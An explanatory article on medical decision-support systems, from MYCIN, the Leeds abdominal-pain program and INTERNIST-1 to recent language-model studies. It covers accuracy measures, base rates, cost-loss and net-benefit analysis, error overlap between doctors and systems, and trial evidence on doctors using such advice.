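# Decision-support systems that can say "I don't know": the value of imperfect advice and how people use it

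## Diagnostic and advisory systems and the people who use them

A decision-support system is software that gives advice on a case to a user, who makes the decision. In medicine, the user is usually a doctor and the advice is usually a diagnosis or a treatment. Researchers have worked on such systems since around 1960. The early ones used probability tables or hand-written rules. Many current ones are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose.

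Suppose a doctor in an emergency department examines a patient with pain low on the right side of the abdomen. The doctor suspects appendicitis but is not sure enough to operate, so they enter the patient's symptoms into a program. The program may return a diagnosis, such as appendicitis with a probability of 80%, or it may report that it cannot give an answer, which is called an abstention. An abstention leaves the doctor with their own judgement, while a diagnosis requires them to decide how much to trust it. They may follow advice that is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or reject advice that is right in favour of their own mistaken judgement, which is called under-reliance.

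### Measuring accuracy

A single accuracy figure does not show how many errors were missed cases of appendicitis and how many were needless operations. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients with abdominal pain.

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags appendicitis | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Program clears the patient | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

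Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program clears, here 640 of 800, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all patients who have the condition, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants to know the chance that this patient has appendicitis, which is 180 of 340, or 53%.

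The last figure depends heavily on the base rate. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 have appendicitis, it flags 18 of them and 196 of the other 980, so a flag is right about 8% of the time. A program that cleared every patient in that clinic would be 98% accurate but useless, because it would miss all 20 cases.

Many systems also attach a probability to their answers. A system is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of appendicitis, about 80 in 100 should turn out to have it. But a calibrated system can still be uninformative. In the first clinic, a program that printed "20%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated, yet the doctor would learn nothing about any particular patient.

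### Where the advice comes in

A system can give its advice before the user has formed a view. This is quick, but the user's opinion is then no longer independent evidence, because the advice may have shaped it.

Advice can also come after users have formed their own judgment. The German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) typically worked out their own diagnosis first, then turned to a language model for a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Experimenters like this order because it leaves a record of what the user thought unaided. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases on their own, then went through them again with a model's leading diagnosis, five alternatives and a warning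 that these might be wrong.

A system that acts as a second reader judges every case independently of the user, as a second radiologist does with a mammogram, and somebody then settles any disagreements. Finally, a system can sort the cases, clearing some and passing the rest to a person. The user may then never look at a case that the system wrongly cleared.

### MYCIN

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on severe infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis. Doctors often have to choose drugs for these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism.

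The program's medical knowledge consisted largely of if–then rules, 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976) gives an example in *Details of the Consultation System*. If an organism of uncertain identity is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

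The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how strongly the premise of a rule counts against or for its conclusion. MYCIN's developers explain in *Major Lessons from This Work*, their closing account of the project, that for favourable evidence it resembles the quantity

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it. The fraction is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the organism had an even chance of belonging to the family, a factor of 0.8 would remove four fifths of the remaining 0.5 and raise the probability to 0.9. Two favourable rules with factors x and y combine into x + y(1 − x). Two weak rules of 0.1 each therefore give 0.19, just under the threshold of 0.2 below which MYCIN left a conclusion out of account.

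MYCIN's certainty factors only loosely resembled probabilities. The experts who supplied them had mixed the likelihood of an organism with the danger of leaving it untreated, and the developers came to think of the numbers as measures of importance. A doctor could not read 0.8 as "right eight times in ten", so calibration had no clear meaning for MYCIN. The developers also found that small changes in the factors, such as 0.7 instead of 0.8, made little difference.

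Doctors using MYCIN routinely lacked some of the information it asked for, since a consultation involved 50 or 60 questions. When the program could not establish whether a rule's premise held, it skipped the rule. The developers compensated by writing several rules that reached the same conclusion from different findings. In one test case, a purple rash was an important sign of meningococcal meningitis, but without it the program would still have recommended treatment for that disease based on the patient's age and spinal fluid. When MYCIN skipped a rule, it still gave the doctor a recommendation based on the remaining evidence rather than abstaining.

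*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested these recommendations on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Nine human sources also supplied a treatment for each case: five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student, and the doctors who had actually treated the patient. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

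| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
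| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's rating was only 65%, but no specialist did better. Much of the shortfall came from disagreement among the judges. In one case, four of them chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug with it and marked the program down. The study supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists, but it does not establish that MYCIN was better, because its lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. No doctor in the study used the advice. The developers had meant to try the program on hospital wards but never did.

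### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

MYCIN's numbers came from expert opinion, while Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built their program on frequencies from patient records. Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that when the team replaced these frequencies with clinicians' estimates, the program did significantly worse.

The method was Bayes' rule, which turns the frequency of findings in each disease into the probability of each disease given the findings. For each of seven categories the program multiplied the base rate by the probability of the patient's findings in that category, then divided by the sum of the seven products:

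P(disease | findings) = P(disease) × P(findings | disease) / sum over all seven.

Among the Leeds patients, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, for which nobody found a cause needing surgery. With only these two categories, the odds of appendicitis start at 85 to 149, or 0.57. Suppose a finding occurs in 70% of appendicitis patients and 20% of the others (invented figures). Because the finding is 3.5 times as common in appendicitis, it multiplies the odds by 3.5, raising them to 2.0, a probability of about 67%. In a hospital where only one such patient in ten has appendicitis, the same finding gives a probability of 28%.

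In 1971 the Leeds team tested the program on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain, without showing the surgeons its output. The program used the information that the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, had collected on first seeing each patient. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, often hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 appendicitis cases and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 6 patients with non-specific pain, while the senior clinicians identified 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27 such patients.

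This is strong evidence that the program used the information well, but weaker evidence about what doctors would gain from it, because the program was compared with doctors who did not see its advice. Trials of assisted doctors came later. The program also depended on doctors for its input, which the team collected on a structured form, and Hasman notes that filling in the form appeared to improve the clinicians' performance.

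The team reported that the program gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7%, and inferred that even when the program was wrong, the right answer usually came second. The average does not support that inference. Even if the program had given the right answer zero probability in all 25 cases it got wrong, a mean of about 92% in the 279 cases it got right would have produced the same average.

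### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, attempted to cover all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base of over 500 diseases and some 3,550 findings. The program gave each disease points for the findings it explained, up to 80 for a finding that occurs in no other disease. It subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease left unexplained. It settled on the leading disease only if no other disease competed to explain the same findings, or if the leader was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Otherwise it asked the user more questions. If it had no useful questions left, it displayed a ranked list of diseases with a notice that it could not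 resolve the diagnosis.

That notice was an early form of abstention, and it seems to have been somewhat informative. In 19 published hospital cases with 43 major diagnoses, 17 of the program's 22 firm diagnoses were right (77%), compared with 8 of the 14 diagnoses at the top of an unresolved list (57%), though these counts are small. Overall, the program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, while the hospital's clinicians found 28 and the expert discussants found 35. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

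INTERNIST-1's developers then began to question how they had expected doctors to use it. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) partly blamed the poor acceptance of expert systems on an over-ambitious model of diagnostic support, in which the doctor supplies the facts and waits for the answer. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed that this model wasted the physician's special skill in observation. According to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, one case also took 60 to 90 minutes, and most clinicians facing a hard case could still do some of the diagnosis themselves.

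The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was a set of tools that left the doctor in charge. The doctor could enter a few puzzling findings and get a ranked list of explanations within seconds to minutes, or name a suspected diagnosis and see which findings fitted it, which were missing and what to check next.

The argument for this design is persuasive, but it overlooks that a doctor in charge of the tools also decides when to use them. Hasman describes a study by Vissers and colleagues in which hospital residents treating fractures were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of cases. People who feel that certain will seldom consult a tool. QMR reached the market, but its sales eventually faltered, which Miller blames on inadequate training of its users.

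### Cases outside the domain

Each of these programs chose from a fixed list of answers, and a patient whose disease was not on the list could still receive an answer from it. This happens with Bayes' rule because its final step scales the probabilities of the listed diseases so that they add up to 1. If the list has two equally common diseases, and a patient's findings occur in one in 1,000 patients with the first and one in 10,000 with the second, the program gives the first disease a probability of 91%, although the findings are rare in both. Eight of the Leeds patients had conditions outside the program's categories, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so it could not diagnose them. It gave no diagnosis in two other cases, but only because the clinicians could not agree on what to enter.

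INTERNIST-1 had a similar weakness. Its rule compared scores with one another but ignored how high they were, so the program could choose the wrong disease simply because the right one was missing from its knowledge base. Such gaps were common. Miller and colleagues went through 42 cases to find their 19 test cases, and excluded the other 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and few checks on whether a case made sense. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered a culture from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted it.

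The builders had recorded how the listed diseases differ from each other. To recognise that a case involves an unlisted disease, a program needs different information, either knowledge of diseases beyond the list or a measure of how unusual the case is as a whole. Modern abstention methods often supply such a measure. Lengthening the list was not an easy solution, since performance fell when the Leeds group added gynaecological disorders and dyspepsia.

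Users therefore had to spot unsuitable cases themselves. Hasman points out that a clinician had to judge whether a patient was suitable for the abdominal-pain program before using it. Harry Pople, the computer scientist behind INTERNIST-1, complained in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982) that most diagnostic programs required the physician to know something about the case beforehand. This requirement is circular, because a doctor who can tell which program suits a patient has already done part of the diagnosis.

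The early programs showed that software could match specialists on a well-chosen task, but they left most of the practical questions open. Can a system help someone who is more accurate than it is? Did doctors who received such advice in trials do better? How much should users change their opinion when the system's advice differs from it, and how often do they make errors by following it? A system that can abstain needs a way to detect cases it can't answer reliably, and somebody has to decide which cases it should handle alone. It also matters what users do when the system gives no answer, and whether any safeguard keeps them checking the answers it gives.

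## When a system less accurate than its user still helps

A decision-support system that is less accurate than its user can still help if it makes its mistakes on different cases. Its advice is useless if it makes all the user's mistakes and a few more. Whether the advice is worth having therefore depends on where the system and the user each go wrong, how serious each kind of error is, and whether the advice changes what the user does. A comparison of overall accuracy doesn't show any of these.

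### Two readers and 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. A doctor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% misses 20 of the ill patients and raises 90 false alarms among the 900 healthy ones. A system with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85% does worse with both groups, missing 25 ill patients and raising 135 false alarms.

Suppose every patient flagged by the doctor or the system has a further test. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to miss an ill patient the doctor missed than one the doctor found. The system then misses a quarter of the 20 ill patients the doctor missed, so 5 go undetected. Among the healthy patients, 90% × 85% = 76.5% are flagged by neither, so false alarms rise from 90 to about 212.

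| Who has the further test | Missed cases | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctor flags | 20 | 90 | 89% |
| Patients the system flags | 25 | 135 | 84% |
| Patients either flags, independent errors | 5 | 211.5 | 78% |
| Patients either flags, half the doctor's misses shared | 10 | 211.5 | 78% |
| Patients both flag, independent errors | 40 | 13.5 | 95% |

With independent errors, the either-flag rule is less accurate overall than the doctor or the system alone, but the doctor may still prefer it. It finds 15 more ill patients and raises 121.5 more false alarms, or about 8 for each extra case. The rule is therefore worth using if missing an ill patient is worse than raising about 8 false alarms. Most people would probably accept that many false alarms if the illness is a cancer and the further test is a scan, but they might not if the further test is an operation.

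Under this rule, the system doesn't change the decision for the 790 patients it clears, or for about 74 patients it flags whom the doctor also flags. It changes the decision for the remaining 136.5 patients, of whom 15 (11%) are ill. The doctor has to decide whether an 11% chance of illness justifies the test.

If the system instead misses 10 of the 20 cases that the doctor misses, and 15 of the other 80, its sensitivity is still 75%. The two together then miss 10 patients, with about 12 false alarms for each extra case found. A study that tested the system alone would report the same sensitivity and specificity in both versions of the example.

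The doctor could also find more cases without the system by flagging more patients. How many false alarms this adds depends on how well the doctor's suspicions separate the ill from the healthy. On the common assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the doctor alone would have to raise about 285 false alarms to find 95 cases, while a doctor and system with independent errors find as many with 212. If the doctor and system tend to miss the same cases, however, they find only 90 with 212 false alarms, and the doctor alone could find 90 with 180. In that situation the doctor would do better to ignore the system and flag more patients.

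A doctor who worries more about false alarms can instead test only the patients whom both doctor and system flag. This misses 20 more cases but avoids 76.5 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 4 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Evidence from weaker systems

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models, using a formula that gave more weight to the more accurate sources. The weakest model did worse than the average physician, but adding its suggestions generally still raised accuracy slightly. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with about 51% of all cases, so physicians were more likely to err on the cases the models missed.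 Because the formula combined the diagnoses, no physician had to decide whether to believe a model.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) tested error overlap more directly by comparing human and language-model forecasts on two sets of questions. On a general forecasting benchmark, the model was more accurate than the humans, but their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and combining the forecasts gave no improvement over statistically corrected human forecasts. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the model's mean squared error was nearly three times the humans', but the correlation was only 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced the corrected human error by about 3%. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian increased its own error by about a quarter, but the correlation fell to −0.34 and the reduction from combining rose to about 6%.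 These gains are small, but both came from a model that was less accurate than the humans.

Byun and Wilder also worked out when a user who does not know how good a system is can be sure of gaining from it. In their model the condition is

γ < δ × n,

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ the smallest plausible covariance between the system's predictions and the truth. The last term, n, is the share of the variation in the user's own estimates that is noise. An expert has a small n, so even a modest overlap in errors removes the guarantee.

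Clinicians have also sometimes gained from systems less accurate than they were. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a system's advice and then made a final decision. In three of them, the clinicians with advice were more accurate than either the system or the clinicians alone, and in all three the system was slightly less accurate than the clinicians alone. In the largest, 21 endoscopists judged clips of bowel lesions. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with advice from a system that was right 73% of the time. They switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 827 times, and from a right answer to its wrong one 540 times.

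In the other four studies, the system was more accurate than the clinicians, who improved with its advice but did not match it. This pattern follows partly from how success is defined. Clinicians who change only some of their answers stay fairly close to their own accuracy, so they seldom reach the accuracy of a much better system.

### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have long had to explain why forecasts that are often wrong are worth paying for. Their standard answer is the cost-loss model, which goes back to the 1920s. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes the model for a user who faces a damaging event, such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and the event costs L if the user is unprotected.

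If the event happens on a fraction o of occasions, a user who always protects pays C on average and one who never protects pays oL. Without a forecast, the best the user can do is pay the smaller of the two, which is E₀ = min(C, oL). A perfect forecast would let the user protect only when necessary and pay E₁ = oC. With a real forecast, let a, b and c be the fractions of all occasions that are hits, false alarms and misses. The user then pays

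E = aC + bC + cL,

and the value of the forecast is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

V = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E₁).

For a given forecast and event, V depends only on the user's ratio C/L. Richardson calculated V for five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. When protection is cheap relative to the loss, protecting every day is better than trusting a forecast that sometimes misses rain. When protection is expensive, the cost of false alarms cancels the savings.

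The value is greatest when C/L equals the frequency of the event, and it then equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the system in the worked example, this is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 when C/L is 0.10. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) reports a lower peak for electricity companies sending out repair crews before storms. The best-placed user got 38% of the value of a perfect forecast from forecasts made one day ahead, and 30% from those made five days ahead.

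A yes-or-no forecast applies the same cut-off to every user. If the forecast is a probability q, users can choose their own. Doing nothing costs qL on average and protecting costs C, so a user should protect when q is greater than C/L. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day forecast had value only for values of C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble, which is a set of forecasts whose spread supplies the probabilities, had value from 0.01 to 0.89. The lower limit matters because real ratios are often low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

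Which of two systems is better can also depend on the user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a physics-based weather model with a machine-learning one that had similar scores on standard measures, by simulating farmers who decide 15 days ahead whether to protect their crops from frost. Using the machine-learning model instead of the physics-based one lowered costs by up to 15% for crops that die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for crops damaged by mild cold. The farmers and their costs were invented, so the percentages are weak evidence about real farms, but they show that systems with similar general scores can differ in their value to a particular user.

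### Net benefit

Medicine has its own version of this calculation. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because measures of accuracy ignored the clinical consequences of errors. It starts from the threshold probability pₜ, the lowest chance of illness at which the user would act. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, acting makes sense when p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm, where the benefit comes from treating an ill patient and the harm from treating a healthy one. At the threshold the two sides are equal, so the odds pₜ/(1 − pₜ) equal the harm divided by the benefit. Those odds are the weight given to a false positive:

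net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ),

where n is the number of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This is a threshold of 10%, with odds of 1 to 9, so the urologist regards a missed cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In the cost-loss model the threshold is C/L.

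At a threshold of 10%, the doctor in the worked example has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.090/9 = 0.070. The table gives the rest.

| Who has the further test | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctor flags | 0.0700 | 0.0575 |
| Patients the system flags | 0.0600 | 0.0413 |
| Patients either flags, independent errors | 0.0715 | 0.0421 |
| Patients either flags, half the doctor's misses shared | 0.0665 | 0.0371 |
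| Patients both flag, independent errors | 0.0585 | 0.0566 |
| Everyone | 0 | −0.1250 |
| No one | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, adding the system under the either-flag rule is worth as much as finding 1.5 more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. At 20%, where a miss is only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the same rule is worse than the doctor alone by the equivalent of 15 cases per 1,000. If the system also misses half the cases the doctor misses, the rule is already worse than the doctor alone at 10%.

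A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. If the doctor's and the system's errors are independent, the either-flag rule is best from just under 1% to 11%, and the both-flag rule is best from about 21% to 82%. Between 11% and 21%, the doctor should ignore the system, because a patient flagged only by the system has an 11% chance of being ill, which is too low to justify the test, while one flagged only by the doctor has a 21% chance, which is high enough.

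So at a threshold of 20%, the system would help somebody who knew nothing about the patients, but it doesn't help this doctor. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call the value of advice to somebody with no other information its standalone value. Its marginal value is the value of the advice and the user's own information together, minus the value of the user's information alone. They prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be anything from zero upwards. For a rare disease, the ratio can be very large if neither the doctor's evidence nor the system's is strong enough to justify treatment but the two together are.

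Thresholds also differ between doctors and between patients. For ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested the model on 894 women. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its accuracy was only 79%, but its net benefit was 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 from giving everyone advanced surgery.

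The model had underestimated the risks, and when the researchers corrected its probabilities, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The correction moved more women above the threshold, including many with benign tumours. Accuracy counts each of these false alarms as heavily as a missed cancer, although anyone who chooses a 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as 9 times worse than a false alarm.

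### Low base rates

Suppose the same doctor and system work in a population where only 10 people in 1,000 are ill. With independent errors, the either-flag rule reduces missed cases from 2 to 0.5 and raises false alarms from 99 to about 233. Only 4% of the people flagged are ill, compared with 31% in the first population. About 1% of the people flagged only by the system are ill, so it adds 89 false alarms for each extra case it finds, compared with 8 in the first population.

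The system can still be worth having, but only for a user whose threshold for acting is about 1% or less. A doctor might have a threshold that low for ordering a cheap blood test for a fatal disease, but would not for ordering a biopsy. Richardson found the same pattern in forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts were valuable mainly to users whose protection cost very little compared with their possible loss.

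### The case against

The worked example leaves out the effort of using the system. Someone may have to enter data, and someone has to read the output and explain to healthy patients why they need another test. If this effort adds a quarter to the harm of each false alarm, a miss is as harmful as 7.2 false alarms instead of 9, and the either-flag rule no longer reduces total harm.

Vickers and colleagues account for the burden of running a system by having users estimate the most patients on whom they would run a perfect test to find one case, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, the either-flag rule raises net benefit by 0.0015, so it is worth using only if the doctor would run a perfect system on more than about 667 patients to find one case. A doctor might do that with a program that reads the patient's record automatically, but would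 not with INTERNIST-1, which needed at least an hour per case.

Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones, can also reduce the system's benefit. In the worked example, about eight in nine of the flags raised by the system alone are false, and in the low-risk population about 89 in 90 are. If the doctor ignores half of them at random, the system adds 7.5 detected cases instead of 15, and about 61 false alarms instead of 121.5. There are still about 8 extra false alarms per extra case, but the doctor gets half the benefit without halving the time spent reading alerts.

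Ignoring alerts can also be sensible. If the doctor dismisses two thirds of the false flags and only one third of the true ones, each extra case comes with about 4 false alarms and the system becomes more valuable. But a tired doctor may dismiss alerts without looking at the patient. Forecasters face a similar problem, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty to the cost-loss model for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. The estimated value of a forecast depended heavily on such assumptions.

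The most serious objection is probably that the doctor and the system may make the same errors, since they usually look at the same scan or notes and some cases are hard for anyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

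Medical images show a milder form of this. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on breast cancers that two radiologists had both overlooked. The models detected 83% and 80% of them, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that the screening programme had found. In the worked example, a drop of 7 percentage points would leave 6.4 missed cases instead of 5. At a threshold of 10%, each extra missed case counts as much as about 9 false alarms, so the drop would remove almost the whole gain.

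A system and its users can make more of the same mistakes when diagnoses are more obscure. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the language model and most of the intermediate and senior physicians got the same 4 of 40 cases wrong. After the physicians saw the model's advice, 3 such cases remained.

When the doctor and the system share data, their false alarms can also overlap, which partly offsets the effect of their shared misses. If the system repeated half of the doctor's 90 false alarms, the either-flag rule would produce 180 in total instead of 212. The rule would then add 9 false alarms instead of 12 for each extra case it caught, even if the system shared half the doctor's misses.

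Hospitals could measure how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case, as Amoei and colleagues propose, but they would need a lot of their own cases to do it. In the paper's invented audit of 1,000 patients, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so both would be wrong in 0.71% if their errors were independent. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice that rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. But even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that the system met this standard, and an audit of 20,000 cases would have a 60% chance.

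An audit of this kind also has to record both opinions separately, because errors that start out independent may not stay independent. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's diagnoses included all of the clinician's 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. A model that has seen the clinician's answer may agree with it for that reason alone, in which case its agreement is little evidence that the answer is right.

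Overlapping evidence can even make advice harmful. The either-flag rule is mechanical, but a doctor who weighs the system's advice may treat its reading of a blood test as new evidence for a suspicion already based on that test. In Amin and colleagues' model, users who double-count evidence this way can make worse decisions with a weak system than with none, even though its advice contains real information.

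## What imperfect systems have done for their users in trials

### Programs for difficult diagnoses

Until the 1990s, most studies of diagnostic programs tested the program without a user. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) reports such a test of four commercial programs: Dxplain, Meditel, ILIAD and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for every case. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. The experts considered only 19% to 37% of the listed diagnoses relevant, but each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that they found relevant and had not thought of themselves.

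To benefit from such a list, a doctor must tell the useful suggestions from the irrelevant ones. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested whether doctors could do this. They recruited 216 faculty physicians, residents and fourth-year medical students at three American medical centres, and gave each 9 of 36 difficult cases. The participants listed their diagnoses unaided, then consulted ILIAD or QMR and made a second list.

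The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of users' lists before they consulted the program and 45.4% afterwards. Users added it in 12.0% of cases and dropped it in 6.0%. This means that users who had missed the diagnosis added it about 20% of the time, and users who had already listed it dropped it about 15% of the time. If those two rates applied to everyone, a doctor who listed the correct diagnosis unaided in more than about 56% of cases would do worse after consulting the program. Better doctors probably drop correct diagnoses less often than that, but the calculation fits the finding that students gained more than residents and faculty.

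No group went through the cases a second time without a program, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from rethinking the cases. Rethinking would not easily explain why QMR helped more than ILIAD. Friedman and colleagues scored the quality of each list and divided the average improvement by the spread of the scores, which gave 0.45 for QMR and 0.20 for ILIAD.

*Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) examined how physicians perform with a program that does well on some cases and badly on others. The study had 108 physicians use QMR to diagnose written cases, in sets that differed in difficulty and in how good QMR's output was likely to be. The physicians did better on the cases where the output was better, and were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even among irrelevant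 suggestions. Berner and colleagues concluded that the program reminded physicians of diagnoses they already knew. This is plausible, but nobody in the study worked unaided, so some of the cases that suited QMR may also have been easier for the physicians.

### Acute abdominal pain

The Leeds abdominal-pain program went through much larger trials, with real patients. In De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks (1974), the program diagnosed 91.5% of 552 patients correctly and the senior clinicians 81.2%, much as in the 1971 comparison. But the clinicians improved markedly during the trial. The share of diseased appendices that burst before the operation, usually a sign that surgery came too late, fell from 36% to 4%. Operations that found nothing needing surgery also became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates rose back towards their earlier levels.

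This reversal makes it unlikely that surgery in Leeds was simply getting better at the time. It also suggests the surgeons had not permanently learned to diagnose better. De Dombal and colleagues thought part of the benefit came from the constant feedback during the trial and from the discipline of collecting information in the form the computer needed.

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the program in eight hospitals, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. They compared periods before and after the computers arrived.

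| | Before (4,075 patients) | With the program available (12,662 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix burst before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Management error that put the patient at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All of these differences except the one in deaths were statistically significant. Part of the rise in the first row came from doctors committing to a diagnosis more often, since Adams and colleagues counted "no diagnosis" as an error. But firm, wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%.

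The program was right in 68.2% of the cases where the doctors used it, well below its 91.8% in Leeds. It now worked from information that junior doctors had collected, and the doctors often left out cases they thought obvious. Its accuracy was only slightly above the 65.3% that the first doctors achieved while it was available.

Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into groups to find out which part of the new routine made the difference, which a comparison of two periods cannot show. All the doctors filled in a structured form for each patient, some also used the computer, and some received regular reports on how often their diagnoses had been right. Accuracy rose from 45.7% at the start to 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. When doctors had all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form accounted for 11 of the 19 percentage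 points gained with the form and computer together.

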